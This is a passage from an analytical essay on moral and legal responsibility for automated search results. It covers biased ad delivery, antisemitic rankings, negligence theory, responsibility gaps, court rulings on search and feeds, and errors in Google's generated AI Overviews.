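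Google told reporters that its advertising system did no racial profiling and that advertisers chose their own keywords. Instant Checkmate's founders told Sweeney that they had given Google the same wording for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. Both companies could have been telling the truth, because an advertiser could supply several versions of an advertisement and Google's software learned to show the version that people clicked most.

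Suppose the software shows each version in proportion to its click rate, and that for mainly black names, 3% of people click the arrest version and 2% click the neutral one. The arrest version then gets 3/5, or 60%, of the showings. If the rates for mainly white names are 2.4% and 2.6%, the arrest version gets 48%. These invented click rates reproduce the Reuters figures, even though nobody at either company gave the software any information about race. Sweeney raised this possibility but could not test it because she had no access to the clicks or the advertiser's instructions.

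### The argument that the makers are not responsible

The companies' replies suggest an argument with three premises:

1. The makers did not choose this result.
2. They could not have foreseen it.
3. People answer only for what they chose or could have foreseen.
4. So the makers do not answer for this result.

The conclusion follows from the three premises. Google stated the first two when it explained its results for "Jew", saying that the ranking was automatic and the anomaly was unpredictable.

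Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, relied on the first premise when he testified to the House Judiciary Committee in December 2018. Representative Zoe Lofgren asked him why an image search for "idiot" brought up pictures of President Donald Trump. Pichai answered that Google matches the word against billions of stored pages and ranks them using more than 200 signals (Price, 2018, *Google's CEO Had to Explain to Congress Why Searching for 'Idiot' Shows*). He added that "we don't manually intervene on any particular search result" (PhoneArena, *Google CEO Pichai speaks to Congress, explains why Trump appears when you*).

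Pichai answered the committee's question well, which was whether Google slanted its results politically. According to Price, a Google bomb had put the pictures there, so outsiders intended that result. But Pichai's answer doesn't show that Google has no responsibility for the pictures, and he didn't claim that it did. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Google and its responsibility for search results* (2016) had already objected to inferring a lack of responsibility from a lack of intent, arguing that a company with so much power over what people read cannot just point to the algorithm and say "this wasn't our intent".

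### Did nobody choose it?

To show how sexist people still are, a 2013 United Nations campaign printed Google's search suggestions, such as "women should stay at home", over the mouths of women in photographs. Noble (2018), in *Algorithms of Oppression*, objects that the campaign blamed the users and ignored the search engine. If a company ranks results by popularity, a minority has little chance of changing how the engine presents it, because the majority does most of the clicking.

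Noble also thinks Google neglected the problem or profited from it. The results for "black girls" that shocked her in 2011 had been much the same in 2009, when a friend told her to try the search. Her evidence for the profit motive is weaker, because she treats advertisements and ordinary results as products of one commercial process, while Google says nobody can buy a better place in the ordinary results. But a company can be at fault for neglecting a problem it doesn't profit from.

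Grimmelmann makes a similar point about the programmers, who gave the computer its criteria and could have given it different ones. Yahoo employed editors to sort websites by hand, so Google's reliance on automatic ranking was a choice. This doesn't show that anyone at Google chose Jew Watch, and the first premise is still true of that page for that query. But the makers did choose the criteria that put the page in the results, and people can reasonably ask them to defend those criteria.

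In November 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* claimed that Google interfered with results much more directly, by keeping blacklists of sites, changing its ranking to benefit the major advertiser eBay, and letting employees push for changes to results on subjects such as vaccines. According to Gizmodo Australia, the newspaper drew on more than 100 interviews and counted 3,200 changes to the algorithms in 2018, compared with 500 in 2010.

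Google replied that the article contained "old, incomplete anecdotes", many from before its current policies, and that it changed search to benefit users, not commercial partners. In Search Engine Land's *Misquoted and misunderstood*, which includes the reply, Barry Schwartz also complains that the claim about blacklists relied on anonymous sources and that the newspaper tested only 17 search terms. Schwartz has written about Google search for 16 years and clearly takes the company's side here. Still, the number of changes is poor evidence that Google interfered with particular results, since all 3,200 could have been general rules.

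Even Schwartz accepts that Google edits autocomplete suggestions and information boxes under published policies. Google also manually removes some pages that break its rules. So the company can intervene, and if its staff know about a result and leave it in place, they have chosen to do so.

### Could nobody have foreseen it?

The result for "Jew" may have surprised Google in 2004. But by 2016 the company had known for twelve years that a query about Jews could bring up an antisemitic page first. Its published explanation, about the words that antisemites use, probably also fits the 2016 result for "did the Holocaust happen". That query was an obvious one to try, even though the engineers could not have listed every query that would go wrong this way.

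Deirdre Mulligan and Daniel Griffin argued in the *Guardian* that Google has a duty to show people "the literal fact of a human rights atrocity" (quoted in Griffin's *What are search results?*). This duty is practical because there are few enough well-documented atrocities for Google's staff to test the obvious questions about each one, though not every possible wording. History News Network's *On Holocaust Remembrance Day, Google Search Still Helps Deniers* called the first repair in 2016 a "cosmetic fix" to one narrow search.

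The second premise also stops being true of a result once somebody reports it. Google removed the suggestion "are Jews evil" within hours of hearing about it, according to The Forward's *Google Yanks 'Are Jews Evil?' Search Suggestion*. But it left "are Muslims bad" in place, although a single newspaper article had mentioned both.

A complaint doesn't always justify removing a page. Google has said that it does not remove pages "simply because" they are unpopular or because people complain, The Independent reported. If it did, anyone could suppress a page by organising enough complaints. Google also prefers changing the algorithm to "manually removing" pages one by one, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Changing the algorithm takes longer, but it can improve results for queries nobody has reported.

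However, the company then has to make the repair and check that it lasts. Mulligan and Griffin (2018), in *Rescripting Search to Respect the Right to Truth*, criticise search companies for answering complaints with explanations and advice that leave publishers and users to fix the results. This happened in 2004. In 2016 Google tried to fix the problem itself, but the denial pages returned the following January, when it could no longer claim that it had not been warned.

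### Must people choose or foresee what they answer for?

The third premise allows responsibility for harms that people could have foreseen, even if they didn't. It therefore leaves room for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. But it makes foresight sound like a matter of yes or no, whereas reasonable care depends on how likely the harm is, how serious it would be and how much it would cost to prevent. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, on which someone is negligent if she fails to take a precaution when

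B < P × L

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose it costs $1 to check the results for one person's name, and one name in 100,000 has a misleading result that would do $50,000 of damage. The expected loss is $0.50 per name, so Google isn't negligent if it doesn't check every name in advance. Once the woman from the earlier example complains, the chance that her result is misleading may be one in two, which makes the expected loss $25,000. Even if a careful investigation costs $200, Google would be negligent to ignore her.

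The formula also makes it hard to excuse the arrest advertisements. Sweeney ran her searches in about a month, 1,373 of them by hand, so a company of Google's size could have made the same comparison for very little money. The formula is less useful for the Holocaust result, because nobody knows what price to put on misleading thousands of people about a genocide.

Some rules hold people responsible for harm they didn't foresee. Under strict liability, a person who keeps a tiger must pay for the harm it does if it escapes, however good the cage was. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré defended a similar principle in ethics, arguing that people who stand to gain from taking risks should also bear the losses. Google gains a great deal from ranking pages automatically, so on this view it should compensate people whom the ranking harms, even if its engineers were careful.

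American employment regulators may also hold an employer responsible, whatever its intentions, if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. Sweeney applied this test to her results for comparison, although the law covers hiring, not advertisements. On Reuters, 40% of the advertisements for mainly black names were neutral, compared with 52% for mainly white names. The ratio is 77%, so an employer with those figures would have failed the test.

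The third premise is therefore false if "answer for" means paying compensation or putting things right. The premise is more plausible if the phrase means deserving blame, since most people wouldn't blame the careful owner of the tiger. Strict liability could also do harm in search, because if Google had to pay for every damaging result, it would have a strong reason to remove any page that somebody complained about, including accurate reports of crimes.

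### Where the unfairness comes from

Even when nobody intends an unfair result, it matters how the unfairness got into the system, because that affects what the makers should have checked. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They distinguish three sources of bias:

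- *Preexisting bias* comes from attitudes or institutions that existed before the system, and can enter it even if the designers have good intentions.
- *Technical bias* comes from technical limits or decisions. In their example, travel agents' screens could show only a few flights at a time, so an airline lost business if the ranking put its flights on a later screen.
- *Emergent bias* appears after people start using a system, because society changes or because the users differ from the ones the designers expected.

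The result for "Jew" had a largely technical cause, since the software treated "Jew" and "Jewish" as different words, but it also depended on how antisemites already wrote. If deniers had learned to write pages that ranked well on Google, the Holocaust result was partly emergent.

The arrest advertisements are harder to classify. If clicks caused the difference, the prejudice existed before the system but entered it only when people began to use it. A designer who looked for bias before launch would have found nothing, because the software at first gave every version of an advertisement an equal chance. Designers of a system with a learned component therefore have to keep checking for old prejudices after launch. Friedman and Nissenbaum thought people should judge a computer system by its freedom from bias as well as by its reliability, accuracy and efficiency.

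### Many hands

Instant Checkmate wrote the words of the arrest advertisements, Google's engineers wrote the learning program, Reuters sold the space and users supplied the clicks. Each could truthfully say that the others had done more. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Nissenbaum calls this the problem of many hands, a phrase she takes from work on government. Her main example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Mistakes in its software, design, testing and use all contributed.

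She also warns against using the computer as a scapegoat. Google's explanation of the results for "Jew", which Grimmelmann sums up as "don't blame us, the computers did it", is a good example. One of her remedies is strict liability for software companies, because it gives them a reason to take care even when nobody can trace a fault to one person.

Another remedy is to assign responsibility in advance. If Google had made one team responsible for comparing advertisements across groups of names, that team would have had to explain why it missed the difference, though it would not necessarily be to blame for the users' clicks that led to it.

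### A responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there may be nobody to hold responsible for what a learning machine does, however clearly a company divides up the work. In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. The makers of such a machine cannot fully predict what it will do after it has learned from its surroundings. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold them responsible for some of what it does, so society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm.

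Matthias's argument doesn't fit the 2004 case, because Google's engineers were still writing their ranking functions by hand, though the company gave the same excuse then as it gives for learned systems. The argument fits the advertisements best, since a program had learned which version to show. But it applies only if the makers lacked control over the harm, and Google's engineers had a good deal of control. They could have stopped the program from learning separately for each name, or refused advertisements that suggested an arrest.

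Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), replies that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people decide what to hold makers responsible for. A company that chooses to release a machine it cannot predict can be responsible for that choice. This argument is convincing when the makers know the machine could do serious harm, but less so when nobody could reasonably have imagined the harm. The antisemitic results and the advertisements both seem to be harms that someone could reasonably have imagined.

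Trystan Goetze accepts that makers may not be to blame for what a learning system does, but argues in *Mind the Gap* (2022) that they should take responsibility for it because their work is so closely connected to the outcome. A parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window may apologise and pay for the glass without having done anything wrong. By the same reasoning, even a careful engineer could owe the woman an apology and a repair. A critic might say that this only describes decent behaviour and gives the woman nothing she can insist on if the company refuses.

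Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), distinguish four things that people may want from the makers: somebody to blame, somebody who can explain what happened, officials who answer to the public, or engineers who accept a duty to prevent harm. One of these can be missing when the others are not. Perhaps nobody at Google deserved blame for the first arrest advertisement that the software learned to favour, but the company could still have assigned engineers to run searches like Sweeney's.

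## How have courts attributed search results?

If a woman sued Google because a search for her name brought up an old court report, whether the judge treated the result as Google's own would depend on where she sued and which law she relied on. Under American free speech law, the government has little power over a ranking that counts as the company's own work, so the company benefits from that attribution, but in a libel case it is better off if the result counts as the work of a machine or of whoever wrote the page. Competition authorities focus more on how a ranking affects rivals. A contract dispute over an automated trade can depend on what the programmer intended long before the trade.

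### Rankings as opinions

In 2002 Search King sued Google in Oklahoma. Search King placed its clients' advertisements and links on highly ranked websites, and the links helped the clients rank higher. Google thought this business undermined its ranking system, so it lowered the PageRank of Search King's own sites.

In January 2003 the court refused to make Google restore the old scores. It held that a PageRank is an opinion about a page's significance, according to Samson's *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc*. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power over speech, protects such opinions unless someone can prove them false. Google admitted that it had deliberately set the score below what its normal algorithms would give, but the court did not think this made the score false. That May the court dismissed the suit and called the rankings "fundamentally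 subjective in nature", according to Pinsent Masons' *Google wins search rankings case*.

Somebody at Google had decided to lower these particular sites in the rankings, so the court had a human opinion to protect. It is less clear whose opinion an ordinary ranking expresses. *No Injunction for SearchKing*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, objected that rankings don't necessarily reflect any person's judgement, except in the sense that the algorithm extracts the collective judgement of everyone who writes web pages. A person claiming to be Search King's lawyer pointed out that Google had a patent on PageRank, and asked how anyone could "invent" an opinion.

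In *Zhang et al v. Baidu.Com Inc. et al*, New York residents who campaign for democracy in China sued Baidu, China's largest search engine, for $16 million, alleging that it kept their articles and videos out of its results in the United States. District judge Jesse Furman (2014) dismissed the suit. He saw a strong argument for protecting nearly all search results, because a search engine resembles a newspaper editor who decides which stories to run and where to put them. On that argument, it makes no difference that software produces the results, since people wrote the algorithms and built their own judgements into them.

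But Furman ruled more narrowly that the First Amendment protected Baidu from these claims, because the plaintiffs themselves had alleged "a conscious decision to design its search-engine algorithms" to favour some political views over others. By accusing Baidu of excluding their work on purpose, they made the exclusion look like an editor's choice.

Search King and Baidu both involved results that a company intended or allegedly intended, so neither case offers much guidance on a page that nobody meant to rank first. Grimmelmann (2014), in *Speech Engines*, argues that the difference between intended and unintended results doesn't matter. Suppose Google's co-founder Larry Page programs a computer to answer "Try Bobo's Drive-In" whenever somebody types "food". The answer is his speech, however many times the computer gives it. Grimmelmann applies the same reasoning to any programming choice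 with "numerous predictable consequences", such as a rule that puts restaurants' own pages above reviews. His argument is convincing for rules whose effects engineers can foresee, but less so for a page that DeepRank scores highly for reasons its designers can't state.

### What if a learned system decides?

In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts, which had not examined everything the laws covered. The majority added that Texas probably could not enforce its law against Facebook's News Feed or YouTube's homepage. Both companies publish standards describing the content they disfavour, such as hate speech, and write algorithms to apply them. The posts come from other people, but the majority held that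 the overall selection is the platform's own expression.

On this reasoning, a general intention can be enough, so nobody at Facebook needs to have considered a given post as long as the algorithm applies standards that people chose. But in a footnote, the majority said it was not addressing algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online" and apply no independent standards.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but asked how much human choice First Amendment protection requires. If people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, she thought the removals were protected even if the algorithm carried out most of them. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also considered platform owners who use an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave a language model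 to determine what counts as hateful. She left open whether a human being has then chosen which views to exclude.

Google does more than the owners in Barrett's example, because it writes a long rulebook for its raters and fits several learned components to their ratings. It therefore has a better claim that the results express its judgement. But the rulebook describes good results only in general, and the learned components determine nearly everything else. Barrett mentioned Google Search only as a function that courts would have to analyse separately, and *Moody* did not decide whether search results are speech.

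Eight weeks later, an appeal court relied on *Moody* in a ruling against TikTok, whose feed had shown ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of a dangerous dare called the Blackout Challenge. She died after copying it. Her mother sued, but a lower court dismissed the case under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for information others provide. Judge Patty Shwartz (2024), in *Tawainna Anderson v. TikTok Inc*, revived the claims about the feed. She reasoned that if selecting and arranging posts is a platform's own speech, then the recommendation was TikTok's speech, and section 230 did not cover it.

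Shwartz limited the ruling to recommendations that do not depend on a specific request. If Nylah had found the video by searching, TikTok might have looked more like a collection of other people's videos than a promoter of them. This distinction helps search engines, but the user's query only partly determines the results. When ten million pages match, the engine's ranking still determines which ten appear first.

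Another judge on the panel, Paul Matey, relied on what TikTok knew. According to the complaint, the company had learned that several children had died after seeing such videos in their feeds, but kept recommending them. Matey thought section 230 protected TikTok for hosting the videos, but not for knowingly distributing and recommending them. His approach doesn't depend on whether a recommendation counts as speech.

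State courts have since reached the opposite conclusion about speech, and TikTok has mostly lost there too. Fourteen states sued it in October 2024 over features that allegedly harm young users. TikTok replied that the First Amendment protects its recommendations. In *TikTok After Moody*, which defends the states' position, law student Alexander Zhao counts at least ten states that have defeated TikTok's attempts to have the cases dismissed. Several judges relied on the footnote in *Moody*. In May 2025 a New York judge described the feed as reflecting "the editorial choices of the user", and that August a North Carolina judge said much the same.

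In *Anderson*, the feed was TikTok's own speech, so TikTok lost the protection of section 230. In New York, the feed was perhaps not its speech, which weakened its claim to First Amendment protection. The difference comes partly from what the plaintiffs alleged. Anderson alleged that the algorithm used facts such as a user's age as well as how users interacted with videos, and TikTok accepted that this algorithm was like the ones in *Moody*. Illinois alleged that the algorithm learned only from those interactions and aimed only to keep users watching. Judges must assume at this stage of a case that the complaint is true, so no court had yet established which description was right.

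Zhao proposes examining an algorithm's inputs and what its makers train it to maximise. He argues that an algorithm can't express its makers' views about content if it uses no features of the videos themselves and its only objective is engagement. By this test, Google's web results would probably count as speech, because the ranking uses the words on each page and an estimate of the page's quality. A ranking based on clicks alone probably would not. Zhao's critics reply that people chose engagement as the goal, so the feed still expresses a human choice. He answers that a feed showing the newest posts first would then count as speech too, as long as its maker claimed that new posts were relevant.

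Some recent plaintiffs have avoided the problem by suing over a platform's design instead of particular posts. In March 2026, as Zhao recounts, a New Mexico jury held Meta liable for $375 million because its app Instagram had suggested the accounts of possible child abusers to young users. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for defective product design. In June the Los Angeles judge refused a new trial because the verdict was based on design features, not content. A plaintiff who sues over design doesn't have to show that anyone chose a particular post, because the engineers chose the design.

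### Who publishes a libel?

To win a libel case, a person must usually show that the defendant published the damaging words, meaning that the defendant took part in communicating them. The leading English case on search engines is *Metropolitan International Schools v. Designtechnica* (2009). The school sold distance-learning courses, including one called Train2Game. Users of an American web forum called the course a scam, and Google's results displayed an extract saying so.

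Mr Justice Eady held that Google had not published the extract. There was "no human input" from Google when somebody searched, because its software ran automatically and the user chose the search terms. Google had therefore not caused the extract to appear in any meaningful sense. The school had complained to Google, but he did not think this made Google responsible. A company that hosts a website can usually delete a page, whereas Google could block particular addresses but could not easily stop the same words from appearing through others. He would not treat Google as having approved of the words while it was trying to block them.

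Eady was right that no employee does anything at the moment of the search. But people had written software to choose extracts, and that software chose this one. Furman called results a company's editorial judgement even though they were also automated. Eady was asking whether anyone had taken part in publishing these words, while Furman was asking whether people's judgements had shaped the ranking.

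In 2012, an Australian court took a view closer to Furman's. A gunman had shot Michael Trkulja in a Melbourne restaurant. As Grimmelmann recounts, a website on local crime put Trkulja's picture near those of notorious criminals, and an image search for his name returned pictures of criminals with his name underneath. Trkulja won A$200,000 from Google and A$225,000 from Yahoo. The judge in the Google case accepted that a jury could find that Google intended to publish whatever its automated systems produced, because it had designed them to do that, so a general intention could in effect cover every result. In the United States, section 230 would have blocked both claims.

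Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, considered a case about Google's autocomplete in May 2013. A businessman had found that when people typed his name, Google suggested adding "Scientology" and "fraud". He said that he had no connection with Scientology and that nobody had accused him of fraud in court. Google had defended similar suggestions in 2012, when Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, sued over suggestions that linked her name with prostitution. A spokesman called them "the algorithmic result of several objective factors", including the popularity of the search terms.

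The court rejected that kind of defence. It reasoned that users expect a suggestion to relate to the name, so the words implied a real link between the man and fraud. It also held that the suggestions were Google's own content, because Google's program had produced them from what other people typed. But the court did not blame Google just for using the program, or expect it to check every suggestion in advance. Google would be responsible only if it learned that a suggestion violated somebody's rights and then failed to prevent it. The judges sent the case back to a lower court to apply this rule.

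In *Google v. Defteros* (2022), the High Court of Australia considered an ordinary search link. George Defteros was a Melbourne lawyer who had represented people involved in the city's gang wars. In 2004 prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to murder, and the newspaper *The Age* published an article about him. The prosecutors dropped the case the following year, but in 2016 a Google search for his name still returned a link to the article. Defteros complained, Google left the link in place for months, and a trial judge awarded him A$40,000.

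The High Court reversed this by five votes to two. The majority held that Google had not taken part in publishing the article, because it had only helped people find something the newspaper had written and put online, and each user decided whether to click. The complaint therefore could not make Google a publisher. The dissenting judges thought Google had taken part, because its search engine was doing what Google designed it to do when it found the article, ranked it and supplied the link.

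The German and Australian rulings can be partly reconciled by looking at who wrote the words. *The Age* wrote the article about Defteros, but no single person wrote the German suggestions. Google's program assembled them from many people's searches, so if Google wasn't responsible for them, nobody was. The English extract falls between the two, since a forum user wrote the words and Google's program selected them. The rulings do differ on whether Google's knowledge matters. In Germany, a complaint gives Google a duty to act, whereas in Australia a complaint about a mere link makes no difference. The woman with the court report would therefore have a weak libel claim against Google in Australia for linking to it, even if she had told the company that it was misleading.

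### A rule that demoted rivals

Foundem, a price-comparison site, fell from Google's top three results to the 70s in June 2006. It complained about its rank, not its reputation. Phillips-Brown notes that the site still did well on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, which suggests that it had not suddenly got worse. Foundem says Google manually exempted it from the penalty in December 2009. At least one search marketer instead blamed the drop on how Foundem built its pages, which may have made them hard for Google's crawler to read.

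Complaints from Foundem and several other companies led the European Commission to investigate Google, and in 2017 the Commission fined it €2.42 billion. The Commission found that Google's ranking algorithms tended to demote comparison-shopping sites, so that even the most successful rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page. Google's own comparison service was exempt from these demotions and appeared in a box with pictures at or near the top. The Commission objected to the combination of demoting rivals and favouring Google's own service, not to the demotions in themselves.

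The General Court upheld the Commission's decision against Google in 2021, and the Court of Justice did so in 2024. Under EU law, a dominant company can abuse its position without meaning to harm anyone, so the Commission did not have to prove that Google wanted Foundem to fall in its results. Intention mattered more for the size of the fine, where the General Court took into account that Google had acted intentionally and not just carelessly.

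Google probably intended something more general than Foundem's fall in the rankings. Its engineers may have written the demotion rule for a whole class of sites, perhaps because many of them offered little original content. But the exemption for Google's own service was a choice about one particular service, and the company almost certainly knew about it.

The US Federal Trade Commission looked at similar complaints and gave much more weight to motive. It closed its investigation in January 2013 after concluding that Google had made the changes mainly to improve its results, and that any harm to competitors was incidental. Google may have foreseen the harm without intending it. Grimmelmann thinks the commission was probably right, and defends the penalty on Foundem as a reasonable way to clear out dozens of similar sites. But he criticises the commission for not setting up regular checks,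 since outsiders can rarely tell whether a search company is following its own standards.

Intention also mattered in an earlier American case. KinderStart, a directory of websites for parents, alleged that it lost at least 70% of its traffic in March 2005 after Google stopped listing it for common searches. It accused Google of attempted monopolisation, which requires a specific intent to control prices or destroy competition. In *Kinderstart.Com, LLC v. Google, Inc*, Judge Jeremy Fogel (2007) dismissed the claim, partly because KinderStart accused Google of steering users towards other companies' sites, which did not suggest a plan to remove KinderStart as a competitor of Google. He also held that free searches were not a market under competition law, so KinderStart would have lost even if it had shown the required intent.

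### A trade that no person agreed to

The clearest account of whose state of mind counts when a program acts comes from *Quoine v. B2C2*, a Singapore case about cryptocurrency rather than search. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's exchange. The programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, for when the program could not find enough market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

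In April 2017 the exchange Quoine failed to update some of its systems after changing passwords, and lost its supply of outside prices. Its software wrongly classed two customers as unable to cover their debts, and bought ether for them at whatever price was on offer. B2C2's program sold about 309 ether for roughly 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received about 12. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

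Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 had known it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held, by four votes to one, that it should look at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades. The programs were *deterministic* (they always did the same thing in the same circumstances), and the court regarded them as carrying out their programmers' decisions. It asked whether the programmer had expected that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept his price, and had meant to take advantage of the mistake. He had not, so the trades stood.

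Lord Mance disagreed. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have thought that something had gone badly wrong. Under this test, what the company finds out afterwards matters more, as it did in the German autocomplete case.

The majority's approach suits rules written by engineers better than it suits learned components. An engineer who boosts recent pages can say what she intended. A trained neural network may also be deterministic, giving the same score every time it gets the same query and page, but nobody decided beforehand what that score should be. A court that examined what DeepRank's makers intended would find that they chose an objective and data and hoped the results would be good.

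### Can a company both claim its results and disown them?

Critics accuse platforms of claiming results as their own speech when that protects them and attributing them to a machine or to strangers when it doesn't. Justice Clarence Thomas, whom Shwartz quotes, complained that platforms are "fully responsible for their websites when it results in constitutional protections" but disclaim responsibility when it could make them liable.

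Google's statements lend some support to this. When KinderStart sued Google in 2006, one of Google's lawyers said that its evaluation of websites was "entirely subjective". The same year, Google claimed on its website that PageRank "performs an objective measurement" of importance by solving an equation with more than 500 million variables, according to The Register's *When algorithms attack, does Google hear you scream?* (2009). Grimmelmann adds that Google's critics are no more consistent, since they want it to show the web as it is except when they dislike the results.

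The best defence of companies that call their rankings both subjective and automatic is that people choose the criteria and software applies them. In the toy engine, an engineer's decision to give quality the same weight as clicks is a matter of opinion, but the software then applies it to every page in the same way, without anyone stepping in.

A company can also claim the order of the results without claiming what the pages say. Booksellers have long been in this position, since choosing which books to sell is a protected activity but doesn't make them responsible for writing the books. In 1959 the US Supreme Court overturned a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book, because the law punished him even if he didn't know what was in it. Section 230 rests on a similar idea and was meant to let an online service edit users' posts without becoming responsible for everything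 it left up. Congress passed it after a court held a service liable for a user's post, partly because the service screened what its users wrote.

This is also a good reply to the Anderson ruling. TikTok's selection of videos can be its own speech while the dangerous instructions in a video remain someone else's. Shwartz acknowledged that her decision might depart from several other appeal courts' decisions. Tom McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, agrees that section 230 should not have blocked the claims about TikTok's design, but doubts the court's free speech argument for that conclusion.

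But the defence works poorly for words that the engine puts together itself, such as autocomplete suggestions, and even worse for generated answers, which people have begun to sue over. It also doesn't protect false statements of fact. KinderStart's complaint quoted Google's website as saying that "there is no human involvement or manipulation of results", yet Google had admitted in the Search King case that it had deliberately lowered a company's score.

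Grimmelmann's version of the defence would hold companies to a stricter standard. He treats a ranking as the search engine's opinion about what its users will find relevant. A website owner's disagreement doesn't make that opinion wrong, but the opinion is dishonest if the company knowingly or recklessly ignores its own standards of relevance. He would also limit the company's immunity for the content of other people's pages once a victim supplies good evidence that a page is defamatory. Google would probably still have beaten Search King under the honesty test, because it had reason to think that paid links made pages look more important than they were. Baidu might have done worse than it did in court. If it hid pages that its users were looking for and didn't tell them, as the plaintiffs' account suggests, its results were not an honest opinion about relevance.

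## What changes when the engine writes the answer itself?

For many queries, Google now shows a generated answer, which a language model writes. The most familiar kind is the AI Overview, a short summary above the ordinary results. AI Mode, a separate tab, gives longer answers and lets users ask follow-up questions.

A link points to words that a publisher wrote, which is largely why Google won the Australian case about the article in *The Age*. A sentence in a generated answer may have no human author. That makes it harder for Google to attribute the sentence to somebody else, but easier to argue that nobody meant it.

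### From a query to a paragraph

Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, published in November 2026, is the fullest official account of the process. Schwartz (2026) quotes the main steps in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. An AI Overview starts with an ordinary search. Google's software checks that the ranked results are relevant and gives the model snippets from those pages. The model may also run related searches, which Google calls *query fan-out*. It then writes an answer based on the results and adds links to pages that support it.

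*Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) gives Google's example of fan-out in AI Mode, in which the model splits "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" into searches about herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals and preventing them. Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, has said that one request can lead to tens, hundreds or even thousands of searches.

Google's ranking therefore still determines much of what the model receives, though it isn't clear which version of the ranking AI Mode uses. Experiments by the marketing agency DEJAN suggested that it relies on FastSearch, a faster but less accurate system built on RankEmbed's signals, but Google hasn't confirmed this. If DEJAN is right, many of the signals that engineers wrote by hand may have little influence on which pages the model receives.

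The links can also mislead readers about where a sentence came from. Google chooses them because they seem to support the answer, so the page linked beside a sentence may not be its source and may not even support it.

### One query, many possible answers

An engineer can usually find out what a search engine returns for a query by typing it in. With a generated answer, she sees only one of the answers the same query could produce.

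One reason is sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the *temperature* controls how much the less likely tokens get picked. If a token has probability *p* at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. Suppose the model has written "On Mondays the café is usually" and has three candidates for the next word:

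| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| open | 60% | 78% |
| busy | 30% | 20% |
| closed | 10% | 2% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature close to zero, it nearly always picks "open". Google recommends a temperature of 1 for developers who connect its Gemini 2.5 models to Google Search, but AI Overviews may use a different setting.

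Small differences add up because each word depends on the ones before it. If a second run had a 99% chance of matching the first at every word, a 100-word answer would come out identical only 37% of the time. Most differences would be harmless, but some would matter, such as "closed" instead of "open".

The model's stored knowledge is another source of surprises. Training leaves a language model with many facts and some falsehoods, and either can end up in an answer even if no retrieved page contains them. Google warns developers that the models in their own products may answer without searching, even when they have access to Google's search engine. Google designs AI Overviews to stay close to the pages they cite, but a model given the right pages can still add something from memory.

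Combining pages can create a false statement that appears in none of them. Suppose one page accurately describes a nurse, and another accurately reports that a different woman with the same name was convicted of theft. If the engine treats them as one person, its answer will include the false claim that the nurse was convicted. Raters could give both pages the highest score for reliability, and an ordinary list of results would leave the reader to notice that the women live in different towns.

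The model also changes often. Rijo counts several replacements in AI Mode since its launch in March 2025, and reports that sources disagreed in August 2026 about which model most users were getting. That November, Google began adding a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, to search a couple of days after starting a major ranking update. Schwartz complained about the overlap, presumably because a publisher whose page vanished from an answer that week could not tell which change was responsible.

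### Rocks and glue

Google gave everyone in the United States access to AI Overviews in May 2024. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of answers that recommended eating rocks or using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google (2024) replied that many of the screenshots were fake, but admitted that some of the strange answers were real and explained what had caused them.

Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked Google "How many rocks should I eat?", and few serious pages discussed it. Google calls this a *data void*. One of the only pages on the subject was satire that a geological software company had republished on its website, so the AI Overview relied on it. The suggestion to use glue came from a discussion forum, where somebody had been joking or trying to provoke people. In a few other cases, the model had misunderstood the language on a page.

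Google had looked for such problems in advance by trying to provoke bad answers, evaluating samples of typical queries and testing the feature on a share of real searches. But questions about eating rocks aren't typical, so these checks could miss them.

Google made more than a dozen changes. It tried to detect nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire and forum posts, and stopped showing AI Overviews for some types of queries. These were general rules rather than corrections to individual answers, much like its response to content farms. Data voids remained, however, and Google still listed them in a 2025 explainer as a cause of lower-quality answers.

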